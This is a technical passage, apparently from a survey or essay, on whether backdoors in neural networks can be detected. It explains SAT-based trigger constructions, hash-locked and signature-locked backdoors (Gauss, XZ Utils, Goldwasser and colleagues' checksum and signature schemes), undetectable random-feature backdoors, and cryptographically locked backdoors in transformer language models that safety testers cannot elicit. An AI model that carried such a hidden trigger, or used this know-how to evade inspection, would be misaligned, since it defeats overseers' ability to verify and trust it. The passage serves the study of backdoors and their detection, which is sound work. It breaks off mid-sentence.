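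$$\alpha_v = \mathrm{clamp}(2v - 1), \qquad \alpha_{\neg v} = \mathrm{clamp}(1 - 2v),$$

where clamp replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1, a job that two ReLU units can do. At $v = 1$ these values are 1 and 0, and at $v = 0$ they are 0 and 1. A clause adds up the values of its parts and clamps the sum again, so it scores 1 if at least one part is true. $M$ is the sum of the scores.

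The finished classifier's first output is $M$, and its second is a constant, which Wurm sets to the number of clauses minus one half, here 1.5. The network assigns the input to the class with the larger output, so it chooses class 2, the attacker's target, exactly when $M$ is below 1.5.

| Patch $u$ | Rest of input $v$ | Clauses satisfied | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
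| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With $u = 1$, the clauses reduce to "$v$ is false" and "$v$ is true". At most one of them can hold, so the network chooses class 2 whatever the rest of the input contains, which makes $u = 1$ a trigger. With $u = 0$, both clauses hold and the network always chooses class 1. The trigger also works when $v$ is between 0 and 1, because with $u = 1$, $M$ then equals $|2v - 1|$, which is never more than 1.

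The trigger is obvious with two variables, but with hundreds, an inspector has to find values for the patch that make the remaining clauses impossible to satisfy together. Checking even one candidate patch is hard, because the inspector has to rule out every way of filling in the rest of the input. That check is about as hard as certifying robustness, which means proving that no small change to a given input alters the network's classification, and the inspector has to search for the patch as well.

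Wurm concludes that detecting triggers is one level harder than certifying robustness. Even with a perfect robustness verifier that answered instantly, no method could find every trigger in polynomially many calls to it unless the polynomial hierarchy collapsed. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and continues with $\Sigma_2^P$, and most complexity theorists believe that its levels are all different. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse search through candidate triggers and test each one. In Wurm's view, his theorem explains why they need this outer search.

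Besides being about the worst case, the theorem assumes that the inspector knows which input positions the patch covers. Not knowing them adds little work for a square patch, since a four-by-four patch fits into a 28 by 28 image in only 625 places. But the proof of hardness does not automatically extend to unknown positions, because a patch somewhere else in the input might also work. The theorem also requires the trigger to succeed on every permitted input, whereas a real attacker would be content with most of them. It does not cover triggers that depend on the rest of the input, like the loan company's low-order digits.

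The proof also requires the trigger to come from a finite set of values. For example, the single clause "$u$ or not $u$" is true for both values of $u$, so the resulting network has no trigger made of zeros and ones. But at $u = \tfrac12$ both intermediate values are zero, the clause scores zero, and the network outputs the target class. This value is therefore a trigger that corresponds to no solution of the logical problem. Wurm proves that detection with real-valued triggers is no harder than $\Sigma_2^P$ and leaves open whether it is as hard. He suggests that such in-between values may explain why scanners that search over continuous pixel values sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted, but he has not tested this on trained networks.

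The preprint's sole author discloses that he used a language model to propose some of the formal definitions and to draft arguments, and says he checked every proof himself. The argument for this theorem is short, and a reader who knows the standard results on logical formulas can check it by hand.

### Recurrent networks and unlimited precision

Undecidability returns when a network can keep using more memory for as long as it runs. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, provided that its units store exact fractions. They made a single number do the work of a stack, a list in which one adds and removes items only at the top. If the bits from the top down are $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$, the unit stores

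$$q = \sum_i \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

For the stack 1, 0 this gives $\tfrac34 + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac{13}{16}$. To read the top bit, the network computes $\mathrm{clamp}(4q - 2)$, which here is 1. To add a bit $b$, it replaces $q$ with $\tfrac{q}{4} + \tfrac{2b+1}{4}$, so adding a 0 gives $\tfrac{29}{64}$. To remove a bit $b$ from the top, it computes $4q - (2b+1)$, which turns $\tfrac{29}{64}$ back into $\tfrac{13}{16}$. These operations use only weighted sums and clamps, which a network already performs. Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's memory tape, with one holding the part to the left of the current position and the other holding the part to the right.

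Each stored bit uses two binary digits of the fraction. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so on a real computer the stack would overflow after about 26 bits.

Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks. Their model of a network has infinitely many registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size. It can add vectors, multiply by matrices and apply ReLU, but it can also set a register to zero, increase or decrease it by one, jump to another instruction, and stop. These additional operations alone make up a general-purpose computer, and the proof that the model can compute anything computable uses only them. The theorem is correct, but it would hold without any neural operations, so it shows undecidability for a conventional computer with a neural network attached.

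In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) apply Rice's theorem to neuroscience. They show that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can always find the smallest set of changes that would make a circuit behave as desired. Applying this result to a trained network also requires care, because although the circuit is a finite graph of nodes, it takes inputs of any finite length, and each node may store a symbol from an infinite set.

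A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton. If it has 1,000 units of 32 bits each, it can be in at most $2^{32{,}000}$ states, even when its input has no maximum length. An inspector can decide whether it behaves identically to an honest fixed-precision network, because equivalence is decidable for any two finite automata. Undecidability therefore requires both unlimited running time and unlimited memory, whether as extra registers or extra digits in a number.

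### Language models and agents

A language model generates text one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Each step takes a fixed amount of computation, but the number of steps can vary. Melo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a model will ever produce the token that ends its answer. Developers therefore set a maximum length.

If the text has no maximum length, it can serve as memory. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can simulate any Turing machine this way. The transformer in effect logs what the simulated machine writes at each step and which way it moves. To find out what is on the machine's tape at the current position, it uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers draw on earlier text, to look up the last log entry for that position. The proof assumes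 that the model can reread all of its text, however long, and that its arithmetic is exact.

Deployed models can take into account only a limited stretch of text, called the context window. If a model with a window of 1,000 tokens always chooses the most probable next token, its behaviour depends only on the contents of the window. There are about $10^{4699}$ possible contents, so the model must eventually stop or repeat itself. Whether it stops is therefore decidable, though this is of little practical use.

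An agent can escape the limit by storing information outside the model. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an unmodified language model connected to an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The halting problem applies to such an agent if its memory can grow without limit. Franco and Gershenson's claim of undecidability is about agents of this kind. Melo and colleagues point out that a system that always halts may no longer do so when a programmer puts it inside a loop. They add that some methods for improving a model's reasoning deliberately prolong the loop by replacing the token that ends the model's thinking with the word "Wait".

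When inspecting an agent for backdoors, it matters whether the inspector asks about the model's individual responses or their eventual outcome. Suppose a secret phrase makes the model issue a command to run some program $M$ and, when $M$ finishes, to transfer money. The money moves only if $M$ stops, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for every $M$. An algorithm can decide whether any prompt up to a given length makes the model issue that command, because this requires only a bounded computation. An inspector could therefore examine only the model's individual responses, but would miss a backdoor whose individual steps all look innocent.

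### Exact arithmetic with exponentials

Everything so far about ReLU networks relies on their being piecewise linear. Many networks also use smooth functions based on the exponential $e^x$. Older ones often use the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and transformers use exponentials to compute how much weight to give each earlier token. If the inputs are exact real numbers, even a small region contains infinitely many, so they can't be checked one by one.

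Linear programming does not apply either. Questions that involve products of unknown quantities belong to the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which Alfred Tarski proved decidable. Wurm notes that reachability for the usual sigmoid-like activation functions is at least as hard as the existential part of this theory, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This lower bound leaves open whether any algorithm can decide reachability for these functions.

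Tarski also asked whether the theory stays decidable when one adds the exponential function. This is still unknown, but Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the extended theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. In 2023 Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz showed that, for neural networks with a particular set of smooth activation functions, the decidability of verification is equivalent to Tarski's problem. So for exact real arithmetic with exponentials, there is no known proof of undecidability and no algorithm known to work without assuming an unproven conjecture.

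The bank's network, however, runs on a computer that rounds every number, including its exponentials, to a fixed number of bits. Enumeration therefore works again and verification is decidable, though still not easy. Wurm cites a 2026 paper by Eric Alsmann, Martin Lange and Marco Sälzer, which shows that verifying networks evaluated in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, when the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains both NP and $\Sigma_2^P$, so rounding can make the worst case harder.

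### Finite programs

The same argument from finiteness can be made about software, because a real computer has finite memory. Melo and colleagues answer this objection by saying that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. This fairly describes checking by listing states, but it does not apply to a mathematical proof about a program, which can cover a vast number of states in a few lines.

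A network can also have more inputs to check than a program. A login program that accepts passwords of up to 16 eight-bit characters has roughly $2^{128}$ possible inputs, far fewer than the $2^{6272}$ of the small image classifier. If the program has no other source of input and always finishes within a fixed time, an engineer can translate it into a circuit of logic gates and then, by the lemma that Goldwasser and colleagues restate, into a neural network. The program and the network then raise the same decision problem, with the same worst-case difficulty.

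Two practical differences remain. An inspector can tell from a feedforward network's architecture how many steps inference takes, but a program's running time may be hard to work out from its code. A program can also carry information over from one input to the next, while a feedforward network can't, because inference leaves its weights unchanged. A dishonest programmer could make the login program accept a second password only after a thousand failed attempts, so an inspector would have to consider sequences of inputs. Programmers can choose to write code with a predictable running time and no memory between inputs, and for small components such as a password check, these restrictions often sacrifice little.

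## The case that the two are the same: triggers locked by cryptography

A dishonest programmer can defeat tools like MineSweeper by making the login program store and compare only scrambled passwords. A neural network can make the same comparison, which is the best reason to think the two kinds of backdoor are alike. Hong and colleagues had already argued for the similarity without using cryptography, by comparing edited weights with compiled code.

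### The comparison with compiled code

Hong and colleagues imagine a customer who sends a specification to an outside company and receives a compiled program. Some tools recognise code from known malware and others remove code that never runs, but they think no automatic tool could find every new backdoor. They expect backdoors in a neural network's weights to be no easier to find. Since networks can imitate logic circuits, an attacker can write any malicious behaviour into the weights. An attacker who knows which defence the customer uses can rebuild the backdoor to get past it.

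Their experiments support that last claim for the defences they tried. In one test on networks that classify handwritten digits, the detection rate of the scanner Neural Cleanse fell to 10%, while the trigger still worked more than 98% of the time.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons to expect that future defences will fail too: nobody can write a perfect virus detector, verifying a network is NP-hard, and recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. These results concern worst cases or unlimited memory, so together they do not prove that defences will fail on ordinary trained networks. Hong and colleagues state their conclusion as a belief, and they accept that for any single backdoored network, some defence exists that detects it. Their claim about networks is therefore roughly what Cohen proved for viruses, that every detector fails on some example, and the example depends on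 the detector.

They add that someone who plants a backdoor has far more freedom than someone who makes an adversarial example. An adversarial example might be allowed to change 1,024 pixels by at most 3%, while someone planting a backdoor can set any of a network's millions or billions of weights. This may explain why researchers have found provable defences against small changes to an input but not against edited weights. However, a scanner that looks for triggers searches the inputs, and an image has the same number of pixels however many weights the network has. The comparison with compiled code is thus an analogy and, unlike cryptography, gives no reason why the trigger in a particular network should be hard to find.

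### One-way functions and the Gauss payload

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A computer can evaluate $f$ in polynomial time, but for a random $x$ of $n$ bits, every polynomial-time algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\big] \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $A$ receives $f(x)$ and has to find $x$ or any other input that gives the same value. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because anyone can check a proposed answer by evaluating $f$ once. In practice, programmers use hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody has publicly managed to reverse it.

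Suppose the dishonest programmer picks a random password $p$, stores $c = f(p)$ in the login program, and admits anyone whose input satisfies $f(\text{input}) = c$. An analyst can read $f$, $c$ and the instruction that admits the user, but to get in, the analyst or a solver like MineSweeper's must still reverse $f$. Guessing works if the password is an English word, but 128 random bits allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities.

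Unlike the argument from the halting problem, this one applies to individual programs. If $f$ is one-way, almost every choice of $p$ gives a program whose trigger no fast algorithm will find.

Analysts found a lock of this kind in 2012 in Gauss, an espionage toolkit that stole browser passwords and bank details. Kaspersky (2012), the antivirus company that discovered it, had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year, most in the Middle East. One module, Godel, carries an encrypted payload. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how the module determines whether to decrypt it.

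The module lists the folders in the computer's search path, along with any program folders whose names begin with an unusual character, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter. For every possible pair from this list, it joins the two names, appends 16 fixed bytes known as a salt, and applies the hash function MD5 about 10,000 times. If the result equals a value stored in the module, it hashes the pair again with a different salt and derives the decryption key from the new hash.

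The trigger is therefore the set of folders on the target's computer. An analyst could use the stored value to confirm a guess, but not to derive the key, because the key is computed with a different salt. The repeated hashing makes each guess about 10,000 times slower. Securelist's researchers tried millions of combinations without success. In August 2012 they published the opening bytes of the encrypted sections and asked cryptographers for help. ICS-CERT and US-CERT, two US government computer-security teams, described the payload's function as unknown.

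Quarkslab (2012), a security company, traces the idea to earlier work by James Riordan and Bruce Schneier, who pointed out that a program in a hostile environment can't safely carry its own key, since whoever captures the program also gets the key. They proposed building the key from data the program collects from its surroundings.

Anyone who reads the login program can see that a correct password admits the user, even without knowing the password. Gauss hides more, because the instructions that run after a successful check are encrypted.

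But a hash lock keeps its trigger secret only until somebody uses it in view of an analyst. Anyone who records the second password can reuse it, and anyone who obtained a list of folders from the intended target could decrypt the Gauss payload.

### Signatures and the XZ Utils backdoor

Digital signatures remove most of this weakness. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$. Sign uses $sk$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a message $m$. Verify takes $vk$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects. The scheme is secure if anyone without $sk$ who is limited to polynomial time has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of their choice. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the theorem that secure schemes exist if one-way functions do.

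A backdoored program can contain the verification key $vk$ and run any command that has a valid signature. An analyst can copy $vk$ out of the program, but can only use it to check signatures, not to make them.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files on Linux, worked this way. It was in the library that came with versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a Linux server remotely, does not use that library itself. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH in a way that loads it, so the backdoor could run inside the login server.

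Securelist's *XZ backdoor* describes how the backdoor replaces a function that OpenSSH calls when a visitor presents a certain kind of certificate. The attacker puts an encrypted command in the large number that forms the certificate's public key. The replacement function decrypts the command and checks its signature with a verification key for Ed448, a standard signature scheme. If the signature is valid, the backdoor can run any command on the server or let the attacker log in with any password. The signed data include a hash of the server's own public key, so a command recorded on one server won't work on another.

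The backdoor's author also disguised the 456-bit verification key by spreading it over 456 ordinary-looking instructions, one bit in each. Securelist's analysts worked out the scheme and reconstructed the key, and Keegan Ryan had already written a program for sending commands to the backdoor. The analysts still could not use it because they did not have the private key needed to sign the commands, as a participant noted on the security mailing list archived by Openwall (2024).

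If the signature is invalid, the backdoor calls the original function and the login proceeds normally. In a preliminary analysis that Alexander Patrakov (2024) copied to the same mailing list, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for infected servers without finding a bug in the backdoor. This is a practical example of black-box undetectability. Detection was much easier with access to the server's files, and the first public report of the backdoor included a script by Vegard Nossum that checked whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable.

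That report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), was by Andres Freund, a software developer who wrote that he was not a security researcher. He had noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors. A refused login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund recorded which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two records diverged. The slow step was code that searched tables of function names while the server was starting.

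The attacker had tried to prevent this kind of investigation. The backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, and Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started the server by hand. But the cryptography protected only the trigger. The delay came from installing the backdoor, which happened whether or not anyone sent a signed command. Valsorda thought the discovery seemed to have happened by chance. A black-box detector has access only to a system's answers, not to how long they take, so even a proof of black-box undetectability would not have ruled out Freund's discovery.

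### A checksum inside a network

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to put the same kind of lock in any classifier. They begin with a simpler version that uses no cryptography. Divide the network's input coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1, \ldots, I_n$, and choose a secret string of $n$ random bits $v_1, \ldots, v_n$. Write $\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)$ for a bit that is 1 if the coordinate $x_j$ is zero or positive, and 0 if it is negative. An input passes the checksum if

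$$\bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\bigoplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The new network $N'$ runs the original network $N$ and the checksum side by side. If the checksum fails, $N'$ returns the output of $N$. If it succeeds, $N'$ returns the sign of one chosen coordinate, which the attacker can set at will.

For example, take six coordinates in three pairs, and let the secret be 1, 0, 1. An input with sign bits (1,0), (1,0), (0,1) has an odd number of ones in every pair, which gives 1, 1, 1. This differs from the secret only in the second pair, so the attacker flips one sign in that pair and the input passes. In general, the attacker needs to flip at most $n$ signs, plus one to choose the output, and never has to make any coordinate larger. An honest input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in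 eight in this example. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind a value of $n$ like 2,048, at which an honest input would never pass by accident.

$N'$ is an ordinary neural network, by the lemma that turns logic circuits into networks. The bank's tests would not reveal the checksum, but anyone who understood the weights could read off the secret $v$ and use it. This makes the checksum even weaker than a hashed password, which can't be recovered by reading the code. Anyone who knew the groups and saw a single triggering input could also find $v$ by counting the input's signs.

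### The signature version

To fix this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a signature check. Split the input into three parts: a message $w$, one bit $y$, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ with room for a signature. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk, (w,y), \sigma) \text{ accepts},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

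The backdoor key is the signing key $sk$. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder chooses $y$, signs $(w, y)$, and writes the signature into the last part of the input. This changes at most $n + 1$ bits.

The input must have room for a signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, which are too long to fit in the low-order digits of a five-field loan application. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 low-order bits, which is enough. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the construction for image classifiers, hiding the message and signature in the low-order bits of certain pixels. The signature checker is a separate block next to the classifier, so adding it does not require retraining the classifier.

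The signature check need not make the network noticeably deeper. Verification normally takes many steps, each depending on the last, but the attacker can include all the intermediate results in the signature. The network can then check at the same time that every step succeeds. With a scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), Goldwasser and colleagues need only four layers.

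Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is at least as hard as forging a signature. The functions $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose some fast algorithm could find such an input. A forger who knew only $vk$ could build $\tilde h$, because building it doesn't require $sk$, then run the algorithm and read a valid signature off the result. If the signature scheme is secure, no such algorithm exists. This holds even for an analyst who has both the honest and backdoored classifiers and all their weights.

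Black-box undetectability follows. A detector $T$ that only submits inputs gets identical answers from the two classifiers until it happens to submit a valid signature, so

$$\big|\Pr[T^{h} = 1] - \Pr[T^{\tilde h} = 1]\big| \le \Pr[T \text{ submits a valid signature}] \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The result also applies to verification programs like Reluplex. If an inspector used one to search for an input that makes the signature check succeed, and it finished, it would return a forged signature. On these networks it must therefore usually run out of time, unless the signature scheme is insecure. A verifier that reported only whether such an input exists would be just as useful to a forger, who could fix the bits of the signature one at a time and check after each whether a solution remained. Unlike NP-completeness, the assumption about signatures implies that nearly every network the attacker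 builds is hard to verify.

### Non-replicability

Suppose an investigator obtains a thousand applications that the loan company has doctored. If the backdoor used the checksum, one would be enough to let the investigator doctor any application. Signatures prevent this because each fits only the application it was made for, so the investigator can resubmit a doctored application unchanged but can't alter the name or income. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggering inputs does not help anyone make new ones. This property also benefits the loan company, because its customers can't set up a rival service.

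The formal definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two outsiders who each try to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The first has only the backdoored model, while the second can also submit inputs of their choice and receive versions that trigger the backdoor. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second outsider's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the first's. The definition allows the second outsider some success because the model may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find. The second outsider may not include in their pair any triggering input they received. Otherwise they could pair it with a slightly altered copy, which the model would probably classify normally.

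In the proof, the outsider who has only the model replaces its $vk$ with a verification key of their own. They know the matching signing key, so they can make triggering inputs and supply them to the other outsider's algorithm. If that algorithm finds a new pair of inputs, the pair must exploit an ordinary weakness of the classifier, because it can't depend on a new signature, which would be a forgery. The pair therefore works on the original model too.

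### Seeing the check and finding the trigger

The signature construction hides the trigger, an input that passes the signature check, from everyone without the signing key, but it hides the check itself only from people who cannot read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the model may be able to tell it has a backdoor, and they did not try to hide the signature scheme. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call the verification logic "easily discoverable through white-box inspection", but they were describing earlier work and did not test this. The lattice version may look more like a trained network, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that it is indistinguishable from one, and they needed a different construction for white-box undetectability.

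For many purposes, finding the signature check is enough. Administrators could replace the two bad releases of XZ without seeing a valid signature, and a bank that found a signature check in its loan classifier could refuse the model. Someone who can edit the file can also find out what the backdoor does by replacing the verification key with their own, as in the proof of non-replicability. This would not work on Gauss, whose instructions can't be decrypted without the missing trigger.

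Finding a signature check does not show whether it is malicious. OpenSSH normally verifies signatures, so an extra check might not stand out. A loan classifier has less reason to contain one, but Ngo and colleagues propose adding such checks to networks for legitimate purposes, such as letting owners prove that a copied model is theirs or giving correct answers only to authorised users.

In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographically locked backdoors into transformer language models. Under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time attacker can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. Safety testers attempt this kind of elicitation when they search for prompts that cause a model to misbehave. Eggen and colleagues describe the result as falling short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still be able to tell that someone had tampered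 with the model.

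## The case that networks hide backdoors better: proofs of indistinguishability

Someone inspecting a network's weights may notice a signature check, even if nobody can find an input that passes it. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction has no such check. The backdoored network has the same architecture as an honest one, performs the same arithmetic operations on every input, and has weights that resemble the random numbers used in an honest training run.

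The property they prove is white-box undetectability, which compares two procedures. Let Train be the algorithm the client asked for and Backdoor the one the dishonest company runs. For every distribution $\mathcal D$ of training data,

$$\{h : h \leftarrow \mathrm{Train}^{\mathcal D}(1^n)\} \;\approx\; \{\tilde h : (\tilde h, bk) \leftarrow \mathrm{Backdoor}^{\mathcal D}(1^n)\}.$$

The sign $\approx$ means that the two are computationally indistinguishable, here even to tests that read every weight. The company keeps the backdoor key $bk$, so the tests never receive it.

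Any fast test must therefore give the same results for both procedures. This includes tests of accuracy, so triggering inputs have to be very rare in ordinary data. The definition is also relative to Train. If the client had asked for first-layer weights that are all 0 or 1 and received a network full of random decimals, it would know at once that the company hadn't done what it asked.

### Random numbers in honest training

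White-box undetectability requires randomness in training. Without it, a client with the data could repeat the training and compare the two files, and any difference would expose the company. But training usually starts from random weights, so two honest runs on the same data produce different files.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this freedom by having the company draw its random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. The company otherwise follows the client's algorithm exactly, and it can even show the client the numbers it used. If the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data, the company could supply a valid one. To catch the company, the client would also need proof that the random numbers were drawn properly.

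For this to work, fast tests must be unable to distinguish the altered distribution from the honest one, and the pattern must give anyone who knows it some control over the finished network.

### Random Fourier features

The main example is a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007, called Random Fourier Features. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

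Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates of $g_i$ and $x$. Each $g_i$ is a vector of independent random numbers from the normal distribution, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The method is popular because it approximates, with much less computation, some ways of classifying inputs by their similarity to known examples.

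The dishonest company picks a secret vector $s$ and chooses every $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −2.5 or 3.5. To use the backdoor, it adds $s$ to the input. This shifts each unit's cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect, so the unit's output approximately reverses sign. For example, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.1$, the unit outputs $\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.1) \approx 0.81$. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle = 3.5$, adding $s$ changes the output to $\cos(2\pi \cdot 3.6) \approx -0.81$.

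Every unit changes sign together, so their weighted sum changes sign too, whatever the output weights are. The backdoor therefore works with any method of training those weights, including methods meant to make the network robust. It could fail only where the sum was almost zero, a case Goldwasser and colleagues exclude by assumption.

In the login program with a second password, a reader of the binary can look for a comparison and a jump, but this network has neither. Collins and colleagues, who programmed the construction with ordinary scientific Python libraries, stress that a faithful version contains no code that tests for the key. The network only computes the formula for $h$, and the numbers in that formula cause the reversal.

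### How a detector would solve lattice problems

The vectors $g_i$ cluster in thin parallel sheets stacked along the direction of $s$, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If $s$ has length 20, the sheets are 0.05 standard deviations apart. Seen from most other directions, the sheets overlap and form an ordinary bell curve. With three coordinates, an inspector could rotate the points until the sheets appeared, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

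Spectral methods fail to detect the pancakes because they look for directions in which data vary by an unusual amount, and the pancakes vary by about the normal amount in every direction, including that of $s$.

The failure of one family of methods would not be a proof. For that, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, in which $y$ is a vector of $d$ independent normal numbers and $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is random and unrelated to $y$, or

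$$z = \gamma \langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a number of at least $2\sqrt d$, and $e$ is a small random error. The solver has to say which. "Mod 1" discards everything before the decimal point, and without it ordinary regression would recover $u$.

In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that a fast method for CLWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. One is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a given lattice is shorter than some length $\ell$ or at least $\alpha\ell$, where $\alpha$ may grow polynomially with the dimension. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for this in high dimensions, even on a quantum computer, and closely related problems underlie the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Collins and colleagues note that a later proof by Neekon Vafa and others also works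 with classical assumptions.

Suppose now that somebody had a fast white-box detector. They could use it on CLWE as follows:

1. Collect pairs and keep only those in which $z$ is close to ½. If $z$ was unrelated to $y$, the remaining vectors $y$ are ordinary normal vectors. If $z$ followed the formula, they are pancakes.
2. Choose a random set of $d$ input positions and put the coordinates of each $y$ there. Fill all other positions with fresh normal numbers.
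3. Use the resulting vectors as the first layer of a network, and train the output weights in the usual way. In the first case this produces an honest network, and in the second a backdoored one.
4. Run the detector. Its verdict on the network answers the CLWE question.

So a fast detector could be used to solve CLWE, and a CLWE solver could be used to solve the lattice problem. This is a much stronger hardness result than the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, which would hold even if hard networks were rare. Here, a fast detector that did slightly but noticeably better than guessing on the networks this procedure produces could be used to solve the lattice problem on even the hardest lattices of the corresponding dimension.

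That dimension can be small, however, and a company that wants a less conspicuous trigger has to accept a weaker guarantee. For an input with $D$ coordinates and any whole number $c$, the theorem allows a key that changes $D^{1/c}$ coordinates and has length $2D^{1/(2c)}$. With $D = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. With $c = 4$, it changes only ten coordinates and has length about 6, but the proof then depends on lattices in ten dimensions, where an ordinary computer can easily find short vectors.

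Collins and colleagues varied the share of input coordinates that the key changes and found no difference at any setting in the first-layer weights or the networks' answers. They did not try to reproduce the lattice proof. Statistical tests can't replace that proof, because an attack on CLWE would more likely come from lattice algorithms than from general tests of normality.

### One layer, one key and a weak advantage

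The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and not changed by training. In most deep learning, training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a pattern planted in the starting weights could survive such training.

They also give a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The company draws the first-layer weights with slightly too much variance along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Moving an input in that direction makes the sums entering the ReLU units vary more. The units keep positive sums and turn negative ones into zero, so more variation raises their average output, which lets the company push the final result up.

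Detecting this pattern is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction with few non-zero coordinates along which data vary unusually. This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns a random network in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of people know each other, except that everyone in one hidden group knows everyone else in it. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can find the group unless it is fairly large. For lattice problems, the hardness of random instances has been linked to that of the worst case, but no such link is known for planted clique.

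The signature construction stops outsiders from copying the trigger, but its signature check is visible to anyone who inspects the network. The random-features construction has no visible check, but anyone who sees an application before and after the company has altered it can subtract one from the other to get $s$, which works on every other application too. Goldwasser and colleagues did not find a construction that is both white-box undetectable and safe from copying, and they point out that standard definitions of program obfuscation are too weak to provide one.

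The lattice construction has a more basic problem. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as how much better the key holder can do than any fast outsider, and report that the lattice backdoor's strength is below one, which means outsiders can do better than the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

The formula for $h$ suggests why. If an outsider moves $x$ by a distance of one in any direction, compared with 20 for the key in the example above, each $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ changes by a random amount with standard deviation one, or about a full turn of the cosine. The units' new outputs are then nearly unrelated to the old ones, and the sign of their sum is roughly a coin toss, so a few attempts should reverse it.

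The outsider's method must work about equally well on honest networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. This limits a further argument by Goldwasser and colleagues, which supposes a training algorithm that always produces networks without adversarial examples. If that algorithm had an undetectable backdoor, no fast procedure could certify its honest networks as robust without also certifying backdoored ones in which every input has an adversarial example. The argument is valid, but honest Random Fourier Features networks don't meet its condition because they have adversarial examples that are easy to find.

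### Statistical undetectability in deeper networks

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction for networks of many layers that avoids the problem of strength. It also hides the backdoor from detectors with unlimited computing power, up to a small advantage. In exchange, the network has to satisfy three constraints:

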